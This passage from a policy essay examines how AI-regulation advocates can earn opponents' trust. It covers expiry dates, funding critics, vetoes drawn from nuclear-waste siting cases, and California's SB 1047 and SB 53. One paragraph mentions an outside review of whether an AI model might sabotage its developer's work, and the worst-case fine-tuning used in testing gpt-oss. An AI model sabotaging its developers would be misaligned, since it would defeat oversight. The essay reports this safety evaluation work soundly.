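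The safety camp can make the matching offer on its own rules. Suppose Lakeshore proposes that limits on publishing open weights end after three years unless Congress renews them. If Lakeshore secretly wanted a ban, this proposal would work against it, because its opponents could end the limits without having to pass a repeal.

### Objections to expiry dates

Companies dislike not knowing which rules will apply in four years, and small ones can least afford to build a compliance system that may become useless. A longer term reduces the uncertainty but also reassures opponents less. Legislators can reduce these problems by publishing the review early and voting well before the deadline. They can also let the costly duties expire and keep cheap ones, such as registration. Some of the uncertainty would exist under a permanent law too, because legislators can change such a law at any time without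 notice.

Lobbyists also get a new opportunity at each renewal. The American tax credit for research spending began as a temporary measure in 1981, and Congress extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. Companies had to keep asking for it, and legislators could keep collecting donations from people with a stake in the outcome. A well-funded side will probably do best under these conditions. An audit office's report makes lobbying harder, because lobbyists have to explain away published figures, but it doesn't remove the advantage of money. A poorly funded group may therefore reasonably ask for a five-year term instead of a three-year one.

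Developers may try to wait for a temporary rule to expire. Most parts of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it passed, according to Hashim and colleagues. If such a law had a three-year term starting at passage and a review nine months before the end, reviewers would have only nine months of experience to judge. A developer could shorten that period further by suing, or by holding back a model until the rule ended. Starting the term when the duties take effect solves most of this problem. Legislators can also extend the term by the length of any court-ordered suspension.

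For many in the safety camp, the most serious objection is that a rule may lapse just as the risk grows, for reasons unrelated to the risk. A 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without antitrust liability shows how this can happen. Roll Call reported that a long-term renewal stalled partly because some politicians objected to a federal cybersecurity agency. Yet almost everyone could see that cyberattacks were getting worse. With open-weight models, a lapse of even a few weeks could matter, because anything a developer publishes in that time stays public.

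Lawmakers can reduce this danger without making the rule permanent. They could allow one automatic 90-day extension, after which the rule would end for good if Congress still hadn't voted. They could set the deadline for a quiet month in a non-election year. They could also keep a narrow emergency power in force, like the FRONTIER Act's expiring orders, so that the government could still stop an obviously dangerous release after the broader rule expired.

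Some risk would remain. A safety group that thinks its rule has a 20% chance of lapsing at each deadline, and that a single release could kill thousands of people, can refuse a full sunset in good faith. It should say which parts of the rule it would let expire, and ask the open-model camp what it would accept in place of the rest.

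## Giving opponents money, access and a veto

If an advocate won't put an end date on a rule, opponents may accept the means to check it or to stop it from growing. Such an offer is hard to fake, because opponents will use whatever they receive to try to win. Among the students Slovic surveyed, the power to close a plant raised trust most. Governments have gone furthest in making such offers over nuclear waste, which stays dangerous for tens of thousands of years and which few towns want. Since the 1970s they have given money, data and sometimes a veto to people who doubted their plans for burying it.

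### What each grant costs and shows

| What the advocate gives | What it costs | What it shows | How it can be empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for opponents' experts | The sum itself, and the risk that they find a serious mistake | The advocate expects the claims to survive a hostile check | The sum is too small, or the advocate can cut it off |
| Access to data | Privacy, staff time and possible embarrassment | The advocate isn't relying on figures that only one side can see | Opponents see selected results, or can't publish what they find |
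| Power to refuse | Possibly the whole project | The advocate would accept defeat | Someone can override the refusal, or the advocate picks a friendly party to hold the power |

Suppose Lakeshore pays Juniper $150,000 to look for mistakes in its estimate of what a testing bill would cost developers. Losing the bill would be as bad for Lakeshore as losing $2 million. If the estimate is honest, Juniper has perhaps a 10% chance of finding a mistake that sinks the bill, so the offer costs Lakeshore about $350,000 on average. If Lakeshore has deliberately understated the costs, the chance might be 70%, and the offer costs about $1.55 million on average. The payment is the same either way, so the difference comes entirely from what Juniper might find. A generous grant without access to Lakeshore's figures would therefore do little to show that Lakeshore is acting in good faith.

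### Sweden pays for the case against

Sweden's nuclear operators own SKB, the company that has to dispose of their waste. SKB's early test drilling met angry protests. Its staff later told British government advisers that the industry had to learn that "you can't just turn up with a digger", according to nuclear-news' *UK's Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) visit to Sweden's radioactive waste facilities* (2026). SKB then looked for willing hosts. Voters in two northern municipalities, Storuman in 1995 and Malå in 1997, said no in local referendums, and SKB left both. In 2009 it chose Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar, which already had a nuclear power plant.

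Östhammar could veto the repository, although the law let the government override a refusal in a case of the greatest national importance. The municipality could also use money from the national waste fund, which is financed by a fee on nuclear electricity, to examine SKB's plans. From 2005 the fund also paid environmental groups. In *Model or Muddle*, Kåberger and Swahn (2015) reported that three of these groups shared €0.39 million a year, and complained that independent researchers critical of SKB couldn't use the fund. Swahn directed one of the groups, the Swedish NGO Office for Nuclear Waste Review (MKG), which had two or three employees.

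SKB planned to bury 6,000 canisters, each with a copper shell 5 centimeters thick, packed in clay about 470 meters down. In its safety case, SKB assumed that copper corrodes very slowly once the oxygen underground has run out. In 2007 researchers at Stockholm's Royal Institute of Technology reported that water corrodes copper even without oxygen. SKB disputed this, and the argument went to the environmental court that advised the government on SKB's 2011 application.

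In January 2018, Nacka District Court accepted the site and most of SKB's investigation but found five significant uncertainties about the canister (*Statement of the Land and Environment Court*, 2018). It advised that the government could permit the repository only if SKB documented its long-term safety despite these uncertainties, and that research planned for after the decision could not count toward this. The radiation regulator gave a more favorable opinion at the same time. World Nuclear News, the industry's news service, described both opinions as positive in *Swedish government gives go-ahead for used fuel repository*, while MKG called the court's opinion a "no".

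SKB sent more evidence in 2019. The regulator accepted it, although its own outside reviewers had rejected it, according to MKG's *The Swedish Government disregards the opinion of the Environmental Court*. MKG also says that SKB secretly dug up copper samples after twenty years in an underground laboratory. SKB published the results in 2020, and MKG read them as showing extensive corrosion. Kåberger and Swahn had pointed out that Sweden's freedom of information law doesn't cover a private company like SKB. So the critics had money but saw the data only when SKB chose to show it.

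The government approved the repository on January 27, 2022, and the minister said research could continue afterward. Six environmental organizations challenged the approval and lost, according to the Supreme Administrative Court's *Judgment in a case regarding judicial review*. Construction began in 2025.

Funding the critics therefore did not stop the project or change their minds, but it helped them put their case to a court that took it seriously, and SKB had to answer in writing. The money ended in 2023, after a new government withdrew it, and MKG closed its office. The funded scrutiny ended before SKB had buried any canisters, and the court expected about 70 years to pass between the start of construction and the closing of the repository.

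### New Mexico's resident critics

In New Mexico, paid critics had better access but no veto. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), in salt beds near Carlsbad, holds waste from making nuclear weapons. Local leaders sought the project in the early 1970s because potash mining was declining. But polls in 1978 and 1980 found that New Mexicans opposed it by nearly two to one, according to *WIPP Lessons for State and Local Officials Considering Hosting a Nuclear Waste Repository* (Bowen, Khan and Ponangi, 2025).

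In 1978 the state set up the Environmental Evaluation Group (EEG), a team of full-time scientists. The federal Department of Energy, which was building WIPP, paid for it but didn't choose its staff, decide what it studied or approve its reports in advance. That description comes from the Southwest Research and Information Center, which led the opposition to WIPP.

Neill and Chaturvedi, in *Twenty Years of Independent Scientific Oversight of WIPP*, describe what the group changed. In 1981 it recommended deepening a borehole near the planned waste rooms. Drillers hit pressurized brine about 920 meters down, and the department moved the rooms 2 kilometers south. The brine seems to also extend under the new location, but the rock there is less disturbed. In 1986 the group documented that a planned shipping container lacked the required double containment. The department resisted for years, then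 adopted a new design that was cheaper and carried 42 drums instead of 36. In 1993, after urging from the group and others, the department dropped a plan to put waste underground for experiments before showing that WIPP met safety standards.

Neill and Chaturvedi worked for the EEG and may give it too much credit, but a borehole full of brine is easy to verify. The EEG was also open to approving the site, and in 1983 it expressed confidence in it while asking for more studies. By contrast, a founder of the Southwest center later explained that keeping waste out of the ground could keep nuclear power plants from opening, so no safety study would have satisfied an opponent with that aim.

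WIPP opened in 1999. The EEG's budget reached $2 million in fiscal 2002, but in April 2003 the department announced a cut to $918,000, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Officials point to cuts in New Mexico's funding* (2004). It later restored part of the money, but the group could afford to operate only until the end of April 2004. The department blamed poor financial management. Timm and Fox (2010) repeat that explanation in *Independent Oversight of Radioactive Waste Management*, but they worked for the company that won the replacement contract. *DOE Threatens to Cut Funding for Independent WIPP Oversight Group* quotes Representative Tom Udall as saying that department officials had "never really liked the EEG or its independence". Both explanations may be true, but in either case the department could end the scrutiny of its own project by cutting the group's funding.

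The department wanted to bury spent reactor fuel in Nevada, but Bob Loux, who ran the state's nuclear office, told the Sun that "no one in Nevada would ever think about cutting some deal" with the department.

Support for opening WIPP rose from 26% of New Mexicans in 1980 to 49% in 1998, when 46% were still opposed. Jenkins-Smith, Silva and colleagues concluded in *Reversing Nuclear Opposition* (2011) that attention to the long, contested review had raised public confidence. But the state had also won $300 million in aid, a bypass around Santa Fe, a ban on high-level waste and a requirement that the Environmental Protection Agency certify the site, so the EEG's separate effect is impossible to isolate. Acceptance of WIPP didn't extend to other projects. In 2023 the state passed a law that effectively bans new storage sites for spent fuel (KUNC, *Amid nuclear energy advances in the Mountain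 West support is growing nationally*, 2023).

### Willing hosts and an unwilling one

Finnish law gives a municipality an absolute veto over hosting a nuclear waste repository. The council of Eurajoki, which already had a nuclear plant, accepted one by 20 votes to 7 in January 2000. Finland issued the operating license on October 22, 2026, and waste burial should begin in the first half of 2027, according to Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026).

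Canada's nuclear waste organization invited communities to volunteer in 2010, and 22 did. It paid them to study the project and promised not to build without a willing host. In 2024 it had two candidates left. The project won 51% of the vote in South Bruce and 77% in Ignace, a town of about 1,200 people. The Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, near Ignace, agreed to further study of the site. The organization chose the Ignace area that November. The Eagle Lake First Nation went to court, arguing that the organization had wrongly left it out of the decision.

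The United States began with a similar promise of fairness. A 1982 law called for two nuclear waste repositories and a comparison of several sites. In 1987, with three finalists left in Nevada, Texas and Washington state, Congress ordered the Department of Energy to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Nevadans called this the "Screw Nevada" law. The state's governor vetoed the site in 2002, as the 1982 law allowed, but Congress overrode the veto within months. Nevada kept fighting, and Congress has provided no money to advance the project since 2010. About 95,000 metric tons of American spent fuel still have no permanent disposal site.

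| Place | Who could refuse | Support | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Östhammar | The municipality, with a narrow override | 82% in 2020, 84% after the 2022 approval | Nuclear jobs, a compensation deal, SKB's support for local sports and culture |
| Eurajoki | The municipality | 20 of 27 council votes in 2000 | Nuclear jobs, a loan for a new home for the elderly |
| Ignace | The town and the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation | 77% of voters in 2024 | About C$170 million over some 80 years |
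| New Mexico | Nobody in the state | 26% in 1980, 49% in 1998 | $300 million in aid, a narrower mission, time |
| Nevada | The governor, until Congress overrode him | About 30% in state surveys | No nuclear plants, a history of atomic bomb tests |

The Swedish figures come from polls reported by SKB and the British government, but MKG also accepted in *Östhammars community tells the government they accept the repository for spent fuel* that 70% to 80% of residents had long been in favor.

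The table doesn't prove that a veto creates support. A search that drops every place that refuses will end in one that agrees, and SKB had already dropped Storuman and Malå. The last two rows also cover whole states, but Carlsbad backed WIPP from the start, and officials in Nye County, which contains Yucca Mountain, wanted that project to go forward. If Nye County had held the veto instead of Nevada, the United States might have a repository there now.

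The Swedish case is more informative because the same company changed its method within the same country. SKB faced protests when it arrived uninvited and much less opposition once towns could turn it away, though the towns that stayed in the process were also very familiar with nuclear power.

*Public Preferences Related to Consent Based Siting* (2013) reports a survey in which majorities of Americans would give a veto over siting decisions to citizens, through referendums, and to governors, but not to advocacy groups. Majorities also thought that a host should be able to withdraw until someone applies for a license, but not after the license is issued. An AI advocate who offers a rival lobbying group a veto may therefore annoy other people, even if the offer impresses the rival.

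### What AI advocates could hand over

Lakeshore could begin by paying five open-model developers $40,000 each to follow a proposed testing rule with last year's models, record their hours and publish the costs. It would first state its own estimate, say $30,000 per model, and promise to support an exemption for small developers if the median cost exceeded $90,000. The $200,000 total is 5% of Lakeshore's income. A neutral foundation should hold all of it from the start, since the EEG and MKG both lost their funding when officials no longer wanted to pay.

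Open-model developers could also have seats on the body that sets a rule's thresholds. The European Union's AI Act creates an advisory forum with places for startups, but the forum can only advise. When independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, hundreds of companies, academics and campaigners commented, and Meta still refused to sign it in July 2025. A vote can give developers more power than a comment, depending on the voting rule. If open-model developers hold two of five seats, a simple majority can lower a threshold over their objections. If lowering it takes four votes, the two can block the change only by voting together.

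Access to evaluation data has some precedents. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests that each had run on the other's models with some safeguards switched off. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access over an alleged breach of its terms, but said it would still allow safety testing. In October 2025, the testing group METR reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its model might sabotage the company's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but criticized parts of the argument.

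These arrangements show some willingness to face criticism, but none of the reviewers came from the open-model camp. The same problem applies to the outside evaluators who began working inside Anthropic in 2026. An open-model developer who thinks METR shares Anthropic's assumptions will learn little from METR's approval. Anthropic could let EleutherAI, which publishes open models, choose one reviewer and guarantee that person the right to publish.

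Open-model developers can offer safety testers access before a release, while the tests can still affect it. OpenAI did something like this before releasing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019, in August 2025. Its staff trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cyberattacks, then showed their methods to METR and other outside reviewers. The reviewers made 22 recommendations but had no power to delay the release. OpenAI reported acting on 11 of the recommendations.

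A smaller developer could give testers the weights for 30 days. In return, the testers would promise to finish on time, show the developer their findings first and publish reassuring results as prominently as alarming ones. Testing is easier to dismiss when it comes after release. In September 2025, the US government published an unflattering evaluation of open models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had already released, and some supporters of open models called it a political attack.

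### How these grants can backfire

Critics may go easy on whoever pays them. MKG didn't. After 17 years of public funding, it called the 2022 approval irresponsible. It's harder to tell whether funding influenced the company that replaced the EEG. In 2006 the company reported that building the concrete barriers planned for WIPP would endanger workers more than the barriers would protect anyone. The analysis may be sound, but the Department of Energy had hired the company. Juniper's camp should therefore choose who receives Lakeshore's money.

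Paid critics may lose the trust of their own side. Barrios and colleagues found that even a small fee lowers readers' trust. The payment hardly matters if a paid developer reports that Lakeshore's rule is expensive, because that contradicts the payer. But if the developer reports that the rule is cheap, other open-model developers will suspect that the result was bought, so the payment weakens the finding Lakeshore hopes for. Publishing the raw time sheets would help, because skeptics could then check the total.

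A veto can block something urgent. Östhammar could have used its veto without causing an emergency, because the Swedish industry says it can store spent fuel safely in pools for at least 100 years. An open release is irreversible, so giving the open-model camp a veto over an emergency order would be reckless. Giving the safety camp a veto over every open release would amount to the ban its opponents fear. A safer veto would cover only changes to the rule. Two open-model members could block a lower threshold for six months, after which Congress could override them in a recorded vote. Emergency orders would remain available throughout.

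Some evaluation data is too dangerous to share. Questions that test whether a model can help build a biological weapon may also teach readers something about building one, and a developer who obtains them can train a model to pass or fail. Testers can still publish the number of volunteers, the success rates and the scoring rules. Opponents could name one expert with a security clearance to read the rest at the laboratory and publish an opinion on whether the summary is fair. The expert should also judge whether the secrecy is necessary, because someone hiding a weak result would also say the data was too dangerous to share.

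## Combining the measures: two California bills and a worked proposal

Advocates rarely use one of these measures alone, and no experiment has tested a combination. The closest thing to a test is a pair of successive California AI safety bills written by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, and signed SB 53 exactly a year later.

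### SB 1047 and its late concessions

Wiener published an outline of SB 1047 in September 2023 and introduced the bill the following February. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Developers would have to test such a model for the ability to cause catastrophes, such as mass casualties from a new weapon. They would also have to take reasonable steps against any danger they found and be able to shut the model down. Wiener (2024) wrote in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* that he had rejected harsher ideas, including a state license for new models and a right for anyone to sue a developer.

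No public model was large enough for the bill to cover. But Meta had trained its biggest open-weight model with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* noted that Meta's next generation could easily pass the limit. Open-model developers feared they would have to shut down copies they didn't control, or be held responsible for what strangers did with them. Wiener told Fortune (2024) that he "did not appreciate how toxic the division is" between the two camps.

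By early summer he had agreed that the shutdown duty would end once a model left its developer's possession, and that the open-source community would get a seat on the board overseeing the new regulator. He made larger concessions on August 15. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for one of the bill's sponsors, lists them. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on computing to modify an existing model would have no duties under the bill, and no agency could change that figure. The amendments also dropped the planned regulator, moved its main tasks to an existing agency, and removed the penalty of perjury for false safety statements. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe.

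In July, Anthropic listed the amendments it wanted and offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. In an August 21 letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) described the new text as about halfway between the original and its own version, and judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

The open-model camp still objected. On August 8, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face had asked for several changes, according to Mozilla (2024), including a legal duty to update the computing threshold regularly as AI proved not to cause critical harms, in effect a reverse trigger. Wiener made some of the changes but did not add that duty. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) credited "many of the positive changes" but still opposed the bill, partly because officials would control the threshold with no obligation to update it "as AI proves safe". The AI Alliance, a group that promotes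 open AI development, said the concerns it had raised in May remained.

Two California Democrats in Congress, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), praised "great improvements" to the bill but still asked the legislature to reject it. They argued that a developer could publish weights in another state and Californians would still download them. Google, Meta and OpenAI had also raised objections, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint.

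The reply from Andreessen Horowitz is the most useful to an advocate. The firm told Wiener it was confident that his intentions were "to protect the security of Californians", and then rejected the bill. The remark may have been only a courtesy, but it shows that an opponent can acknowledge an advocate's good faith and still oppose the bill.

Others read the concessions as proof of bad faith. The newsletter From the New World wrote that "these changes should have come in April", and would have if Wiener had genuinely been trying to improve the bill. This is partly unfair, because Wiener had asked for comments since 2023. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) complained on July 1 that neither firm had sent him a detailed proposal. But Anthropic, which was friendlier, also wrote that the bill's supporters had underrated its unwanted side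 effects "until very late in the process". The legislature passed the bill two weeks after the August amendments. Concessions made that close to a vote look like an attempt to win votes, even if the bill's author would have accepted them a year earlier.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe. He objected that the bill singled out large, expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it didn't rest on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI.

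### SB 53 and the experts who came first

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had recruited experts to advise the state. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. The group published a draft report in March 2025 and received more than 60 comments. Reviewers included Yoshua Bengio, who had endorsed SB 1047, and Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to change society slowly.

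*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025, final version) endorsed no bill. It recommended that the state judge AI by its marginal risk, require developers to disclose more, protect whistleblowers and collect reports of serious incidents. It also stressed that outsiders should verify companies' claims.

Wiener built SB 53 on those recommendations, then cut it further. The table draws on an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), which called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor".

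| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Test before release, and don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety plan and follow it, report on each new model, and report serious incidents |
| Outside audits | Required | Removed before the final vote |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, or 30% for repeat offenses | $1 million per violation |
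| Who can change the computing threshold | A state agency | Only the legislature, after yearly advice that must consider the open-source community's views |
| Expert group | None | Chosen by the governor |
| Last major cuts | Two weeks before the final vote | About a week before the final vote |

The heaviest duties in SB 53 apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The bill doesn't limit the publication of weights, and it creates no new liability for harm, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

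More than 50 organizations supported SB 53, including unions, children's groups, AI safety groups and Anthropic, which contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". Two industry bodies, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce had welcomed the veto of the first bill in 2024, saying the bill "would have stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber, 2024). In 2025 the chamber and two technology associations opposed SB 53 unless it was amended. They thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements" and asked for more, including 60 days to correct violations before any penalty.

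Mozilla, EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz are on neither the committee's list of supporters nor its list of opponents. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, so the absence of these four doesn't show that Wiener had persuaded them. They may have seen no threat in a bill that didn't restrict open release.

The Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

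### Four explanations and two cases

SB 53 required much less of developers than SB 1047, which is the simplest explanation for why it became law. That doesn't fit Newsom's stated reasons very well. He had faulted SB 1047 for regulating by size, but SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and adds one for revenue, even though his own experts had cautioned against judging developers by general measures of company size. He may have been consistent, since a crude threshold does less harm when the duty is to publish documents, but his written objection can't have been decisive.

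The expert group probably helped, though more through its standing than its advice. Newsom had asked for the report, so vetoing a bill based on it would have been awkward, and the group's three leaders welcomed the law in the governor's announcement. But the final bill dropped the requirement for independent audits, which best matched the report's call for outside checks.

The timing of the concessions explains little, since Wiener made deep cuts to both bills in the last days. But the evidence had changed. Bommasani and colleagues noted that signs of danger had grown even between their March draft and their June report. For example, OpenAI had said its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

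National politics had changed too. Joe Biden's executive order on AI was in force when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. By the time he signed SB 53, Donald Trump had rescinded the order and the Senate had refused to freeze state AI laws. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025) justified the law partly by Congress's failure to act.

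We can't separate these explanations with only two cases, because the content, process, evidence and politics all changed between them. The legislature passed both bills, so the difference in outcome came from two decisions by one governor. New York offers a partial check. Its legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025 without an expert group convened by the governor, and Kathy Hochul signed it that December after changes that brought it closer to SB 53. That suggests a narrow bill and an inactive Congress may be enough. But New York could copy a law that California had already enacted, so it isn't an independent case.

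Neither outcome measures how much opponents trusted Wiener. Since SB 53 left out testing before release, its success doesn't show that any amount of good faith would be enough to pass a rule that covers open-weight models.

### A proposal from start to finish

Suppose Lakeshore, the invented safety group, wants a bill to cover what SB 53 left out. The bill would require tests before release and bar developers from openly releasing the weights of any model that fails. Lakeshore first interviews ten open-model developers. Most doubt that a group funded by a shareholder in a closed lab can be neutral, and doubt that the rule will stay as narrow as it starts.

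| Measure | What Lakeshore chooses | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Alder's founder sells the $300 million of stock in the closed lab before the campaign begins. Lakeshore publishes the sale, its audited funding, and each draft of the bill on the day a legislator receives it. | The bill could raise the value of that stock, so publishing the tie without ending it would mostly help opponents |
| Joint study | The 400-person trial with Juniper, finished before anyone introduces the bill | The result can still shape the bill, or stop it |
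| Trigger | Models above 10^26 operations take the test. A limit on publishing weights applies only if the model adds 15 points or more, and the rule loosens after two results in a row of 6 or less. | It gives Mozilla's 2024 complaint an answer in the text of the law |
| Expiry date | The power to limit publication ends after three years of testing | Lakeshore gives up the part of the bill it most wants to keep |
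| Outside judge | A panel with members from both camps picks the laboratory. A retired judge, whom Juniper picks from Lakeshore's list of three, holds a $200,000 deposit and rules on whether Lakeshore has kept its promises. | Lakeshore can't grade its own tests or its own conduct |

Lakeshore keeps taking Alder's money because it couldn't afford the other measures without it. Its half of the study costs $300,000, and it also pays $200,000 for developers to try out the rule. With the deposit, these costs total $700,000, or 17.5% of its $4 million income. Without Alder's money, they would be 39% of the remaining $1.8 million.

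The trigger uses computing only to decide which models take the test. Bommasani and colleagues recommend this use because a developer can estimate how much computing a model will need before training begins, but computing alone predicts danger poorly. Outsiders can repeat a laboratory test, so the second stage doesn't depend on the developer's word.

Suppose the trial finds a gap of 17 points. Under their agreement, Juniper has to support testing for models at least this capable, but it can still dispute the rest of the bill. It objects that small companies can't afford the test, so the bill has the government pay for their tests. SB 53 exempts companies below $500 million in revenue from its heaviest duties, but Lakeshore doesn't copy that exemption because a small company can build a dangerous model.

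A gap of 4 points would have ended the bill under the same agreement, with $300,000 spent and some supporters wondering why.

### How far the effects add up

Suppose Juniper's director starts out 20% sure that Lakeshore is sincere. The weight of each measure depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a sincere group is to take that step than an insincere one. The figures here are illustrative, because nobody has measured these ratios.

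| What the director sees | Sincere groups that would do this | Insincere groups that would do this | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure and the sale of the stock | 78% | 60% | 1.3 | 25% |
| A joint study with agreed consequences | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 45% |
| A bill with a reverse trigger, an end date and outside judges | 60% | 30% | 2 | 62% |
| One clear breach of a promise | 5% | 50% | 0.1 | 14% |

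A belief of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. If the measures are independent, the director multiplies the odds by each ratio:

0.25 × 1.3 × 2.5 × 2 = 1.625, and 1.625 / (1 + 1.625) = 62%.

The breach multiplies the odds by 0.1, which leaves odds of 0.1625, or a probability of 14%, lower than where Lakeshore began. Repeating all three measures with the same force would bring the director back only to 51%.

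As with Osgood's small steps, the measures count for less if the director sees them as a single gesture, perhaps because a consultant recommended the whole package. If the director gives credit only for the strongest measure, the director's belief rises from 20% to 38%, and a breach then cuts it to 6%. This is why the trigger, the end date and the judges, which are all in the same bill, already share one row.

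Lakeshore can make the measures more independent by spacing them out, so that an insincere group would have to decide each time whether to continue. The study does this best, because Lakeshore must keep cooperating after it has seen a result.

### What goes wrong

Unlike its opponents, Lakeshore's allies already think it is honest. They want to know whether it still wants strict rules. Suppose an ally is 90% sure that it does, and that a group that no longer wants strict rules is twice as likely as a committed one to accept a reverse trigger, and twice as likely to accept an end date. After Lakeshore makes both concessions, the ally's confidence falls to 69%. The clauses that reassured Juniper make Lakeshore's allies suspect a sell-out, and some of its 900 small donors may leave.

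Coalitions can survive concessions. SB 53's three sponsors and most of its allies apparently stayed after the bill lost its audits, most of its largest penalty and its protection for contractors who report dangers. They had seen a stronger bill die the year before, which probably made a weak law easier to accept. Anthropic's allies were much angrier about its leaked federal draft in 2026, which they had not seen beforehand. Lakeshore should therefore show allies the terms before Juniper signs, list what it won't trade away, and accept that some allies will criticize it in public.

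It must not reassure them by saying that the end date is a formality. If that remark leaked, opponents would rightly treat it as the breach described in the table. Juniper has the same problem when it endorses testing, because other open-model developers may call it a traitor, so Lakeshore shouldn't advertise the endorsement as a surrender.

Opponents may also accept a concession and then ask for another, as the business groups did with SB 53. This is ordinary bargaining and doesn't prove bad faith, but an advocate who gives way each time will end up with an empty bill. In his public letters, Wiener asked critics for suggestions but not for a promise of support in return. Anthropic had said in advance which changes would win its support, and it shifted its position when it got about half of them. Lakeshore should ask critics for a similar list and a public statement of what they will do if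 they get those changes.

A careful process can also finish after the danger has arrived. If Lakeshore spends two months on interviews, three on the agreement with Juniper, six on the trial, three on the paper, nine on the bill and six on setting up the laboratory, it would need 29 months, so a January 2027 start would mean finishing in mid-2029. If open models trail closed ones by nine months, they would match today's best closed models long before then.

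Some of these steps can overlap, which might cut the total to about 14 months. Legislators could hold hearings during the trial on a draft with the numbers left blank, and the panel could choose a laboratory while the bill moves forward. Lakeshore should also give Juniper a deadline to sign and look for another partner if it passes, because an opponent who only wants delay could otherwise prolong the negotiations. If testers find an urgent danger before the process is finished, Lakeshore can support a short emergency order without abandoning the longer process.

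A fair process can make a bad rule look better than it is. Lakeshore's bill could have honest funding, a sound study and an end date, and still do little good if most users download Chinese models that are never tested. Lofgren and Eshoo made much the same objection about other states in 2024, and proving sincerity doesn't answer it. A director who is sure of Lakeshore's good faith may still be right to oppose the bill. Lakeshore should say so, and argue for the rule on its merits rather than cite its concessions as a reason to pass it.

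### A checklist for opponents

A skeptic can put the same eight questions to an advocate in either camp, and the answers should be documents or actions. Several good answers that come from one decision should count roughly as one. The skeptic should also note when a small group can't afford a step that a rich one refuses to take. Trying the questions on one's own side first also helps. In July 2024 Wiener's bill would have done poorly on the third question because no result would have forced officials to loosen it. Andreessen Horowitz would have done poorly too, because it hadn't yet told Wiener in any detail what it could accept.

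| Question | A good answer from a safety group | A good answer from an open-model group |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays you, and who gains if you win? | It names its donors and their stock in closed labs | It names its investors and chip-makers, and values its free computing |
| What does your proposal cost your own side? | Closed models face the same tests | It accepts at least one duty that binds open-model developers |
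| What result would change your position? | A stated result that would end a limit on open weights | A stated result that would justify one |
| Who decides whether that result has arrived? | A laboratory that open-model developers helped to choose | A laboratory that safety groups helped to choose |
| What do you lose if you break your word? | A deposit that someone else holds | A deposit, or a contract that testers can enforce |
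| Did you act before anyone made you? | It published its draft bill before a leak | It gave testers access before release, when they could still affect it |
| Do your allies hear the same thing? | Its donors know that the rule may end | Its investors know that some models may have to stay closed |
| When did you last accept a result you disliked? | It stopped citing a danger after a test found little | It changed or held back a model after a test found a danger |
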